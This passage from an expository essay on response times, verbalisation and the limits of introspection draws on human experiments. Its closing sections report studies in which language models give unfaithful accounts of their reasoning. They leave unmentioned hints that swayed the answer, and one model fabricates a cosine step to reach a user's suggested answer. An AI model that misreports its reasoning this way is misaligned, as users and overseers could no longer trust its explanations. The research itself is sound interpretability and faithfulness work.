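| Middling | 0.6 and 0.85 | 1.31 s, 82% correct | 1.30 s, 91% correct |
| Very hard | 0.3 and 0.42 | 0.54 s, 61% correct | 0.94 s, 70% correct |

The less able person spends about half a second on both the very easy problem and the very hard one. The more able person takes longer on the very hard problem because it is worth it for them to keep working on it. On the problem of medium difficulty, the two take about the same time, although one makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

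Gonçalves compares this to students who hand in an exam early, who often do either much better or much worse than the rest. Similarly, an acquaintance who answers "15" to the fly puzzle after two seconds may have seen the trick, or may have decided the puzzle wasn't worth the trouble.

If people can't judge difficulty in advance, they have to use the same boundaries for every problem, and harder problems always take longer. The older adults who answered general-knowledge questions did take longer as the questions got harder. This counts against the model only if the hardest questions were hopeless enough to make giving up worthwhile, and it's unclear whether they were.

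Since time is an ambiguous sign of difficulty, Gonçalves proposes measuring difficulty by paying people an extra cent for choosing one of the two answers. In the model, the payment changes more choices when the problem is harder, because people are less sure which answer is better.

### Whether fast choices are intuitive

Dual-process theories distinguish intuitive thinking, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberate thinking, which is slower and makes demands on memory. Some researchers have reasoned in reverse and treated fast choices as intuitive. But a choice can also be fast because it is easy, as Krajbich and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary experiment on whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. If the experimenter offers fine ales and cheap bourbons, most choices of ale will be easy and therefore fast. A second experimenter with better bourbons and worse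 ales would find the opposite, and neither would have learned anything about intuition.

In the experiment on dividing money, selfish choices were no longer faster once the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one option. The individual results fit this explanation. The more often someone chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones, with a correlation of 0.6. People who chose each option about half the time took almost equally long over both.

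Krajbich and colleagues also produced a speed difference on purpose. In another experiment, 41 people had chosen 216 times between $25 now and a larger sum later. Impatient choices took 1,169 milliseconds and patient ones 1,229, not a significant difference. The researchers then kept only 140 of the choices, selected to make the immediate money look more attractive. In this subset, impatient choices took 1,152 milliseconds and patient ones 1,257, a significant difference. A researcher who had used only those 140 questions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

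Krajbich and colleagues adapted a cooperation experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who had found that people who decided faster were more generous. Each player in a group of four received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot. In the original, every unit in the pot paid each player 0.5 units. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play at this rate and also at 0.3 and 0.9.

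At a rate of 0.9, giving costs little and helps the others a lot. The faster half of the players gave more, as in the original study: 70% of their money, against 58% for the slower half. At 0.3, where giving is expensive, the faster half gave 14% and the slower half 38%. At the original rate of 0.5, the faster half gave 43% and the slower half 53%, but this difference could easily have been chance. The researchers point out that people gave slightly more than half of their money on average in the original study and slightly less than half in theirs, so generosity was the easier choice in the original study and selfishness was easier in theirs.

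These experiments undermine an argument that generosity is intuitive, but they don't show that it isn't. Krajbich and colleagues say that people may have a general bias towards cooperating, and that their results don't address experiments that put people under time pressure.

Pennycook and colleagues reply that many dual-process theorists already reject labelling answers by their speed, and call it the labelling fallacy. They find more support for dual processes in problems where a description conflicts with a statistic, such as when somebody sounds like an engineer but comes from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. The conflict slows people who answer from the description, but less if the group has 700 lawyers and 300 engineers. People who answer from the statistic take about as long with either group.

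If choices simply took longer when the options were closer, the numbers should affect how long both kinds of answer take. Pennycook and colleagues argue that people who go with the statistics spend most of their time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions. People who go with the description are slower only if they notice the conflict, and they are less likely to notice it when the numbers are moderate. A single-process model might be able to explain this, but it would need an additional assumption.

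### Right at the first attempt

According to the standard dual-process account, someone who correctly solves a problem that has a tempting wrong answer thinks of that answer first and then corrects it. Slow correct answers seem to support this account, but they may also come from people who reasoned carefully from the start and were never tempted.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, asked people to answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after thinking it over with no time limit. In one type of problem, a study includes 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person drawn from it at random is described as "strong". The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer more likely. The other type asked whether a conclusion follows logically, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow.

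The four experiments had about 100 participants each. To discourage deliberation, some experiments gave participants only three seconds for their first answer, roughly the time people needed just to read the question and click. In some, participants also had to keep a pattern of dots in mind.

After thinking it over, people were right on 40% of the problems about groups and 48% of the logic problems. They had been right from the start in 75% of those cases for the group problems and 88% for the logic problems. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on only 10% of the group problems and 6% of the logic problems. The deadline and the dots did not make immediate correct answers less common.

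Since each question had only two possible answers, some of these people must have guessed correctly. Bago and De Neys reply that guessing would have affected answers just as much on control problems, where the tempting answer was also the right one. First answers to those were right about 93% of the time for groups and 77% for logic. If every wrong first answer to a control problem was an unlucky guess, there were as many lucky guesses. If people guessed just as often on the difficult problems, a rough upper limit is that lucky guesses could account for about a fifth of the correct first answers about groups and half of those about logic. The finding is therefore quite secure for the group problems and less so for the logic problems.

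In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews similar results for other reasoning problems, moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money. He also describes a large study of classic reasoning problems in which hurrying or distracting people reduced their accuracy from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helped, but people often answered correctly without it. De Neys concedes that participants in such experiments may still have deliberated a little, since dual-process theories don't specify how long deliberation takes.

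It is also unclear where the good intuitions come from. People who have often worked with percentages may have practiced that reasoning until it became intuitive, like the chess players who judge a position in five seconds. If so, their fast correct answers would depend on reasoning they once had to do deliberately.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The best-known problems with tempting wrong answers make up the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. In another, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, so 100 machines need 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, not 100 minutes. In the third, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake on day 48, so they cover half of it on day 47, not day 24.

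In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 students and found a correlation of only 0.18 between total time and score, so differences in time accounted for about 3% of the variance in scores. Psychologists often treat a low score as a sign of "cognitive miserliness", an unwillingness to make the effort to think. If this were the main cause, people who took longer should have done much better.

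| Problem | Median time, correct | Median time, tempting wrong answer | Median time, other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35.0 s | 19.4 s | 27.3 s |
| Widgets | 28.8 s | 24.3 s | 34.3 s |
| Lily pads | 28.2 s | 25.0 s | 50.6 s |

Correct answers were significantly slower than the tempting wrong one only on the bat-and-ball problem. On the lily-pad problem, the slowest people were those who gave a different wrong answer. They had clearly made an effort but perhaps lacked the arithmetic to solve the problem. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels" rather than misers.

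The longer times for correct bat-and-ball answers are compatible with De Neys's report that people who solve this problem are often right immediately. The times in the table run from when the problem appeared until the student submitted an answer, so a student who thought of 5 cents at once could have spent the next twenty seconds checking it.

### Fast mistakes

Very fast answers are more often wrong on some problems. Rubinstein (2013), in *Response time and decision making*, used a website where game theory students in dozens of countries answered questions set by their teachers. One question asked how often the letter F appears in a short text. The answer is six, but many people miss the F in "of", which occurs three times. Only 37% of 5,324 students were right. Those who answered "three" typically took 11 seconds less than those who answered correctly.

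Another question asked students to choose between two gambles, one of which was clearly better when the prizes were compared carefully. About half of the students chose the worse one, including 70% of the fastest quarter and 25% of the slowest quarter. Students who were usually quick on the site's other problems were also more likely to get this one wrong, so a general habit of hurrying may partly explain the errors.

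This is evidence against a fast answer, but its strength varies by question. For the gambles, learning that a student was in the fastest quarter should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that they were wrong from about 50% to 70%. For the letter F, the estimate should rise only from 63% to 71%, because even in the slowest quarter 54% were wrong. Both questions have a tempting wrong answer that somebody in a hurry will find first. On the easier general-knowledge questions, the first answer that came to mind was usually right, and faster answers were more often right than slower ones.

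Rubinstein also found a case in which people who took longer made more mistakes. He asked 729 students, most of them graduate students in economics, to make 36 comparisons between holiday packages that differed in destination, price, hotel and food. A mistake meant contradicting oneself, for example by preferring Paris to Rome, Rome to a cheaper Paris trip, and the cheaper Paris trip to the first one. Students with at most three contradictions finished about a minute and a half sooner than the others. Many of the students who never contradicted themselves seem to have followed a simple rule, such as always putting the destination first. The slower students may have been trying to weigh all four features, which is more thorough but makes it much harder to be consistent.

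## The delay between reaching an answer and saying it

A person can be slow to answer even after they have finished thinking. Suppose someone asks a film fan who played the villain in an old thriller. She may have no idea yet, she may be undecided between two actors, or she may be picturing the right man's face but unable to find his name. Only the last is a verbalisation delay, because she already has the answer and lacks only the name. The listener hears the same silence in all three cases. If she were shown photographs of the cast, she could point to the actor at once in the last case but not in the others.

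She might also know her answer and how to word it, but be reluctant to say it. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) describes a telephone caller who asked whether somebody would be in his office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, the caller answered his own question with "Probably not." Gaps of 0.7 seconds or more tend to come before unwelcome replies.

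### From a thought to a sound

*Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) summarises a standard model by the psychologist Willem Levelt, in which people plan what they say in three stages. They choose a message, find the words and grammar to express it, and articulate the result. Psychologists usually time these stages by asking people to name pictures. A person takes about 0.6 seconds to start naming a familiar object, and Levinson and Torreira give estimates for each step, taken from an analysis of many experiments.

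| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Recognise the picture and choose the concept | 0.175 s |
| Select the word | 0.075 s |
| Retrieve its sounds | 0.080 s |
| Divide the sounds into syllables | 0.125 s |
| Prepare the movements of speech | 0.145 s |

The first step is working out what to say. The other four take 0.425 seconds in total, a fair estimate of the verbalisation delay for one easy word.

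This estimate is probably low for ordinary speech, because most of these experiments let people practise the pictures and their names beforehand. One experiment without practice found averages of more than a second. Jodzio, Piai and colleagues (2023) note in *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production* that average naming times range from about 0.45 to 0.62 seconds even among similar experiments. They tried to disrupt individual steps in naming by applying magnetic pulses to three areas of the brain at different moments. Areas towards the back of the temporal lobe mattered earlier than an area in the frontal lobe, roughly as the model predicts, but the results also depended on how fast each person named pictures.

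Longer answers take longer to prepare, although people start speaking before they have planned every word. They need about 0.75 seconds before naming two objects and about 1.5 seconds before describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball. Two people who solve the fly puzzle at the same moment could therefore start speaking almost a second apart if one says "fifteen" and the other explains the shortcut.

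### Replies that begin during the question

In conversation, people reply much faster than these figures seem to allow. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a study of yes-or-no questions in ten languages, in which the average gap before the response was 0.21 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.01 seconds in Japanese to 0.47 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent study of 24 languages, in which the average gap between speakers was only 0.06 seconds. According to *Breathing for answering*, people need at least 0.21 seconds to produce even a single rehearsed syllable. A typical gap is therefore just long enough to start saying a reply that is already prepared, so people must plan their replies while the other person is still talking.

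For *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015) recorded the brain activity of 24 people taking a spoken quiz in Dutch. Each question had one version with the key clue in the middle ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and another with it at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). Within about half a second of hearing the clue, participants' brain activity changed in a way that suggested they were preparing to speak. The change was smaller in another 30 people who only had to remember the questions. When the clue came early, planning began about 2.4 seconds before the question ended.

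When a question contained an early clue, participants answered 0.64 seconds after it ended, compared with 0.95 seconds for the other questions. They had about three seconds to prepare the early-clue answers, counting from when planning began, and much less time for the others. A pause measures how much of the work was left when the question ended, so someone timing only the pauses would wrongly conclude that participants had thought for less time about the questions with an early clue.

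People don't always start planning an answer as early as they could. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants heard a description of four objects and then described four others in the same way. They could see both sets from the start, but usually began to plan only when the other speaker was about to name the last object. Planning while listening is hard because the two tasks compete for attention and for the same vocabulary. This may be why the quiz participants were slower than people in ordinary conversation even when they got a clue early.

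Some very short gaps in recorded conversations also come before a continuation of the speaker's own remark or a noise of encouragement, rather than a reply. Meyer discusses a German corpus in which software had divided the speech into segments, most commonly one word long, which is too short a time to plan a reply. But 24% of the segments continued what the same speaker had already been saying, often while both people were talking. Once researchers joined these up, the median turn rose from one second to 3.4 seconds, which is long enough to plan an answer. Another 23% of the segments were noises of encouragement such as "uhu", which require hardly any planning.

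What counts as a long gap also depends on local habits. In *Expanded transition spaces*, Gardner and Mushin (2015) studied conversations between Indigenous Australians. Long gaps were frequent in these conversations, and the speakers did not always treat them as a sign of trouble.

### Starting with "um"

When a speaker uses an easy opener such as "uh" or "Well…" to gain time, the rest of the delay falls inside the answer, where, as Meyer notes, people pause, repeat themselves and correct mistakes. An observer who measures only the time before the first sound will miss this later delay.

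Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words with different meanings. Speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" a longer one. In a large collection of British conversations, silence followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" only 28%. In *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree also reanalyse interviews with Hillary Clinton, whose silences averaged 0.42 seconds after "um" and 0.34 after "uh".

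Other psychologists reply that these sounds may only be symptoms of difficulty, which listeners have learned to interpret. Clark and Fox Tree answer that speakers sometimes run "the" and "uh" together as "thee-yuh". These speakers have to change the vowel in "the" before they reach the "uh", so they must have planned both. This is good evidence that speakers plan some fillers, but not that they plan all of them. On either account, a listener who hears "um" can tell that something is delaying the speaker, but not whether it is the answer or the wording.

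Some people may give less warning of a delay. In *Quantification of speech and synchrony in the conversation of adults with autism*, eight of the autistic participants (13%) left at least one gap of more than five seconds before speaking, while no one in the comparison group did. The researchers suggest that these participants may not have used fillers.

### Reasoning without language

The idea that people can reach an answer before they have words for it assumes that they can think without words. Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, and that he had to search for them laboriously afterward. But he may have used words without noticing.

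People with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, provide a better test. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) explains that if some kind of reasoning depends on the same mental resources as language, everybody with a severe loss of language should be bad at it. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that the evidence is against such dependence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises the evidence that people with severe aphasia can still solve arithmetic and algebra problems and work out what other people are thinking. In a number puzzle described by The New York Times (2024), they are shown that 123 becomes 321 and can see that 456 should become 654.

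*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, which impairs both speaking and understanding. Neither could name a single picture aloud. When they wrote the names, one got 24 out of 60 right and the other got 2. Their performance on a wordless task about events nevertheless led the researchers to conclude that the task does not require the brain's language network. The network was active when healthy people did the same task, so people may use language for problems they could solve without it.

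*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* objects that researchers use "severe aphasia" for very different conditions. Many of the patients who reason well have lost their grammar but can still match words to pictures, and they may talk to themselves silently. On this view, the best test is to study patients who can neither produce meaningful language nor match words to pictures, and those patients reason badly. The objection applies to the two people with global aphasia because they did well at matching words to pictures.

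The same researchers had found that stroke patients with lower language scores also did worse at sorting cards by a hidden rule and at completing visual patterns. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, aphasia particularly affected performance on patterns that required relating several features to each other. But a stroke can damage several neighbouring areas of the brain, so two abilities can decline together even if neither depends on the other. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* makes this point about the patients it describes. As a group, they had trouble with some kinds of sorting, but two who could name fewer than 5 of 60 pictures sorted objects as accurately as healthy people.

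*Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an older study of 17 people with global aphasia. Some had almost normal attention, memory and non-verbal intelligence, while others had severe problems with all of these. How well patients understood speech did not predict which group they fell into. These results make it hard to argue that losing language always destroys reasoning, but they don't settle whether particular kinds of reasoning need language.

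Adults with aphasia also learned to reason before they lost their language. *Brain function in language and associated networks* argues that autistic children who speak few or no words are a better test. It reports that their understanding of meaning never reaches normal levels, even when their non-verbal IQ is normal. But autism affects much more than language, so the missing language may not be the cause.

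Even tests without words may involve language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* gives the example of arranging pictures to make a story. Psychologists have often classed this as a perceptual task, although people may tell themselves the story as they go.

For an observer, whether this person used language to reason matters more than whether reasoning requires it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 by muttering "340, and 68 more" is using the words to keep track of the calculation. Someone explaining a plan may notice halfway through that it won't work. In such cases, putting the thought into words is part of the reasoning, so the time it takes includes thinking as well as verbalisation.

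### When the cause of the delay is known

Sometimes an observer has good reason to think that a delay comes from saying the answer rather than working it out. People who stutter usually know what they want to say but have trouble getting the sounds out. If a man who stutters gets stuck on the first sound of "fifteen", his response time goes up, but if he repeats that sound several times, the delay comes after he has started speaking.

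A person who types with a communication device may take much longer to give an answer. At a hypothetical ten words a minute, a one-word answer takes 6 seconds and a twelve-word answer takes 72. If the device speaks only complete messages, the listener hears nothing until the end, so response time mostly reflects the length of the answer. The typist may also keep answers short to save time, so a short answer doesn't necessarily mean simple thinking.

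People speaking a second language have more trouble finding words, and *Pausing behavior of late bilingual and monolingual English speakers* notes that they are generally slower at naming pictures. They may not be slower when somebody else supplies the words. In *Non-native speaker pause patterns closely correspond to those of native speakers*, Matzinger, Ritt and Fitch (2020) found that non-native speakers with excellent English paused for about as long as native speakers when reading a text aloud, despite their foreign accents.

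Matzinger, Pleyer and Żywiczyński (2023), in *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution*, tested whether listeners make allowances for slow replies from non-native speakers. They played short recorded exchanges in Polish to 100 native speakers. Some exchanges began with a trivia question, such as whether potatoes or lettuce were the first vegetables grown in space. Others began with a request, such as "Could you make me a black coffee?", and the other person always agreed. The reply came after either 0.2 or 1.2 seconds, from either a native speaker or a Chinese learner of Polish with a distinct accent (University of Vienna, *Can you make me a coffee?*, 2023).

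When native speakers paused for longer before agreeing to a request, listeners rated them as less willing, but the length of the pause made no difference to how willing learners of the language seemed. On the trivia questions, listeners rated both groups as less knowledgeable and less confident after a long pause. The researchers later reversed the experiment, with 100 Chinese listeners and Polish learners of Chinese. The University of Vienna's *People evaluate speech pauses and cognitive states in conversation in similar ways* reports almost the same results for this version.

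An example with invented probabilities shows why the allowance for requests makes sense. Suppose 20% of people who agree to make coffee are really unwilling. A native speaker pauses for a long time 50% of the time if unwilling and 10% if willing, so a long pause raises the probability of unwillingness from 20% to 56%. Now suppose that speaking a second language alone causes a long pause 80% of the time, whether or not the speaker is willing. The chance of a long pause is then 90% for an unwilling second-language speaker and 82% for a willing one, so a long pause raises the probability of unwillingness only from 20% to 22%.

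In this example, a quick reply still lowers the probability of unwillingness to 12% for native speakers and learners alike, because difficulty with the language can explain only a delay. But if a learner of Polish were silent for twenty seconds before agreeing to make coffee, the language would probably not be the whole explanation.

The same reasoning should apply to trivia questions, since a learner also needs time to find words for those answers and may need longer to understand the question. Matzinger and colleagues suggest that listeners treat requests differently because willingness matters more for cooperation than knowledge. That might explain why listeners think harder about requests, but it doesn't justify rating learners lower for a pause that their second language could have caused.

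## Can a thinker report how the answer was reached?

A listener who can't tell what caused a pause can ask the thinker. In the story about von Neumann, the questioner learns about the series only because von Neumann tells him. But people don't always know how they reached an answer, and they may give a confident account of it anyway.

### Causes that people miss or invent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people work out a plausible reason, much as an outsider would. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson changed one feature of a situation, measured its effect, and asked people whether it had affected them.

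In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that it had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Unlike the knit or the weave, a pair's place on the table doesn't seem a sensible reason to prefer it.

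People also named causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect.

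Nisbett and Bellows compared participants with outsiders more systematically. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor, in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

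| Rating | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The other three ratings give them stronger support, because two groups that make the same mistakes are probably relying on the same assumptions, whereas two groups that are both right may agree simply because they know the truth.

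Critics who reanalysed this experiment objected to its statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson were also poor at predicting the effects, as most of the features they had expected to matter made no difference.

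### Defending a choice nobody made

The stockings study compares groups, so it can't show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Somebody who chose the pair on the right might have preferred it in any position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

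Participants noticed only 46 of 354 photograph swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned afterwards. In most of the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some people mentioned a feature that only the wrong woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so their explanation can't have come from a memory of the choice. Others described the woman they had originally chosen, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Many explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other.

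Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists had often cited but had not developed into a research programme.

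The trick proves that some people sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, but not that people usually do. Participants explained their choice while looking at a photograph, which made it easy to describe what they saw. A quick preference between two strangers' faces also leaves little to remember, whereas a person who has just done a calculation may remember several steps.

### Saying thoughts aloud

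Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to. Such thoughts stay in short-term memory for a few seconds, so someone thinking aloud only has to voice them, or find words for them if they are images. People who have to explain their thinking, however, may need information they never attended to, and will then infer it. Many steps also happen too automatically to report. For example, people can give their mother's maiden name at once but can't say how they found it.

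Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that many of the participants had faced questions they could not answer from memory. A student who had read only one version of the Updike extract couldn't remember how the other version would have felt. Questions such as "Why do you suppose you did?" also invite people to theorise. Both points are good. Ericsson and Simon's complaint that the questions came too late is less convincing, because the experimenters often asked them within seconds.

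The two sides also disagree about an experiment from 1931 by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. But fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everybody who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint, while those who said the solution came to them in a single step did not. On their view, people reported the hint if they had attended to it.

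Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not, which is hard to explain if they were remembering their thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the twirling weight seemed to them a more plausible source for the idea.

Thinking aloud can preserve steps that people later overlook. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which people sometimes felt that the solution to a block puzzle had come out of nowhere, but recordings of what they said while working showed that it had developed gradually. Practice can leave less to report. In another study, people used words from earlier lists to help them remember new pairs of words. After ten extra rounds of practice, fewer of them reported doing so, probably because they now remembered the pairs directly. People doing Logan's alphabet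 arithmetic may have made a similar shift, from calculating answers to remembering them.

Thinking aloud would be less useful if it changed how people think. Fox, Ericsson and Best reviewed 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011). Each study compared people who spoke while doing a task with others who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who stayed silent, perhaps because explaining made them think more carefully.

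This supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining, although Ericsson was testing his own theory. But people can get equally good results by different methods, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that their thinking was unchanged. Other researchers have found that talking can interfere with recognising faces and solving insight problems. Every kind of reporting tended to slow people down, so an observer who asks for a running commentary can't treat the response time as normal.

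How much an observer can learn by asking depends on the question. Someone who thinks aloud during the fly puzzle might say "twelve miles, then a fifth of that" or "they meet in an hour", which would reveal their method. Asking straight afterwards what they remember thinking may recover some of the same steps. Asking why the shortcut occurred to them is more likely to produce a theory than a memory. To find out whether a hint led them to the shortcut, an experimenter would have to give the hint to some people and not to others.

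Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know facts about their own past and can often describe intermediate results. So it may be better to ask "Have you heard this puzzle before?" than "How did you solve it?" But a person can forget having heard it, or hide the fact, as the young man at the Aberdeen Proving Ground hid his calculations.

Ericsson and Simon trust a report more if it gives particular steps instead of just naming a method. In the story, von Neumann says only that he summed the series. If most people added that the first leg was 12 miles and each later leg was a fifth as long, that would be better evidence that they had summed the series. The same details would not prove much about von Neumann, who could have worked out both figures while replying.

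### A model's account of its own arithmetic

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. Many models now produce written reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. An account of reasoning is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer.

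In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

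Children learn that method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It had learned to add through a separate process of adjustment, so its explanation did not have to match how it added. Like the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, it gave the explanation an outsider would have guessed. It had also answered in one word before the researchers asked for an explanation, so the explanation could not have helped it find the answer.

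### Hints that models do not mention

When a model writes its reasoning first, the text can affect the answer but may still leave out something important. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested people. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

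Newer research found higher rates, but they depended on the judging method. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models from several families and found that they acknowledged hints in 69.7% of cases when a Claude Sonnet model judged the text, and in 82.6% when a different automated method did. The two rates differed by 43 percentage points for hints that encouraged the model to agree with somebody's opinion, possibly because a model can mention an opinion without saying that it relied on it, and judges may differ over whether this counts. The models also differed from those in the 2025 study, so the higher figures don't establish that written reasoning has become more faithful.

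In *Lie to Me*, acknowledgments of hints appeared more often in the models' written reasoning than in the answer text that followed. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that is disclosed in the reasoning.

Written reasoning can also contain steps that the model did not take. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It couldn't calculate this cosine directly, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

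Ericsson and Simon's preference for specific steps is little help with the cosine, because 0.8 is already specific. They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. The hint experiments fit this remark, but the cosine does not, because the text contains a false step.

### When written reasoning changes the answer

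Despite these failures, written reasoning seems to affect the answer. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They had five open models write out their reasoning on multiple-choice questions, cut each text off after a tenth, two tenths and so on, and made the model answer immediately. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the models got between 31% and 42% right with no written reasoning and between 49% and 73% right with all of it.

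The extra text might have helped just by being there or by containing useful words, so the researchers replaced it with other text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with no written reasoning, across all five models and two sets of questions.

| Text before the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
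| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

The models therefore relied on the content of their reasoning about the question, and mostly on its order as well. Written reasoning is like muttering during mental arithmetic in that it is part of the calculation as well as a report of it.

Written reasoning can therefore be informative but incomplete. For example, a model might correctly rule out two of four answers to a chemistry question in its written reasoning, then choose between the other two because of a hint it never mentions. A reader would learn how it ruled out two answers but not why it chose its final answer. An explanation written only after the answer, like the one about carrying the 1, can't have helped produce it.

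Written reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the science questions, 7–11% of answers were right with no written reasoning but wrong with the full reasoning. The models became more confident as the reasoning went on, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Other researchers have found that much of the text makes no difference to the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that models often keep the same answer throughout, and produce much of their reasoning after the answer last changes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a method that detects when the answer becomes fixed and works across several model families.

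These findings are compatible with the large gains that Ballon and colleagues measured, because a model can benefit greatly from written reasoning on some questions and gain nothing on most. On their other set, 12,032 questions from many fields, accuracy rose by at most 33 points, and no more than about 5% of answers went from right to wrong. So at most about 38% went from wrong to right, and at least about 57% stayed right or stayed wrong.

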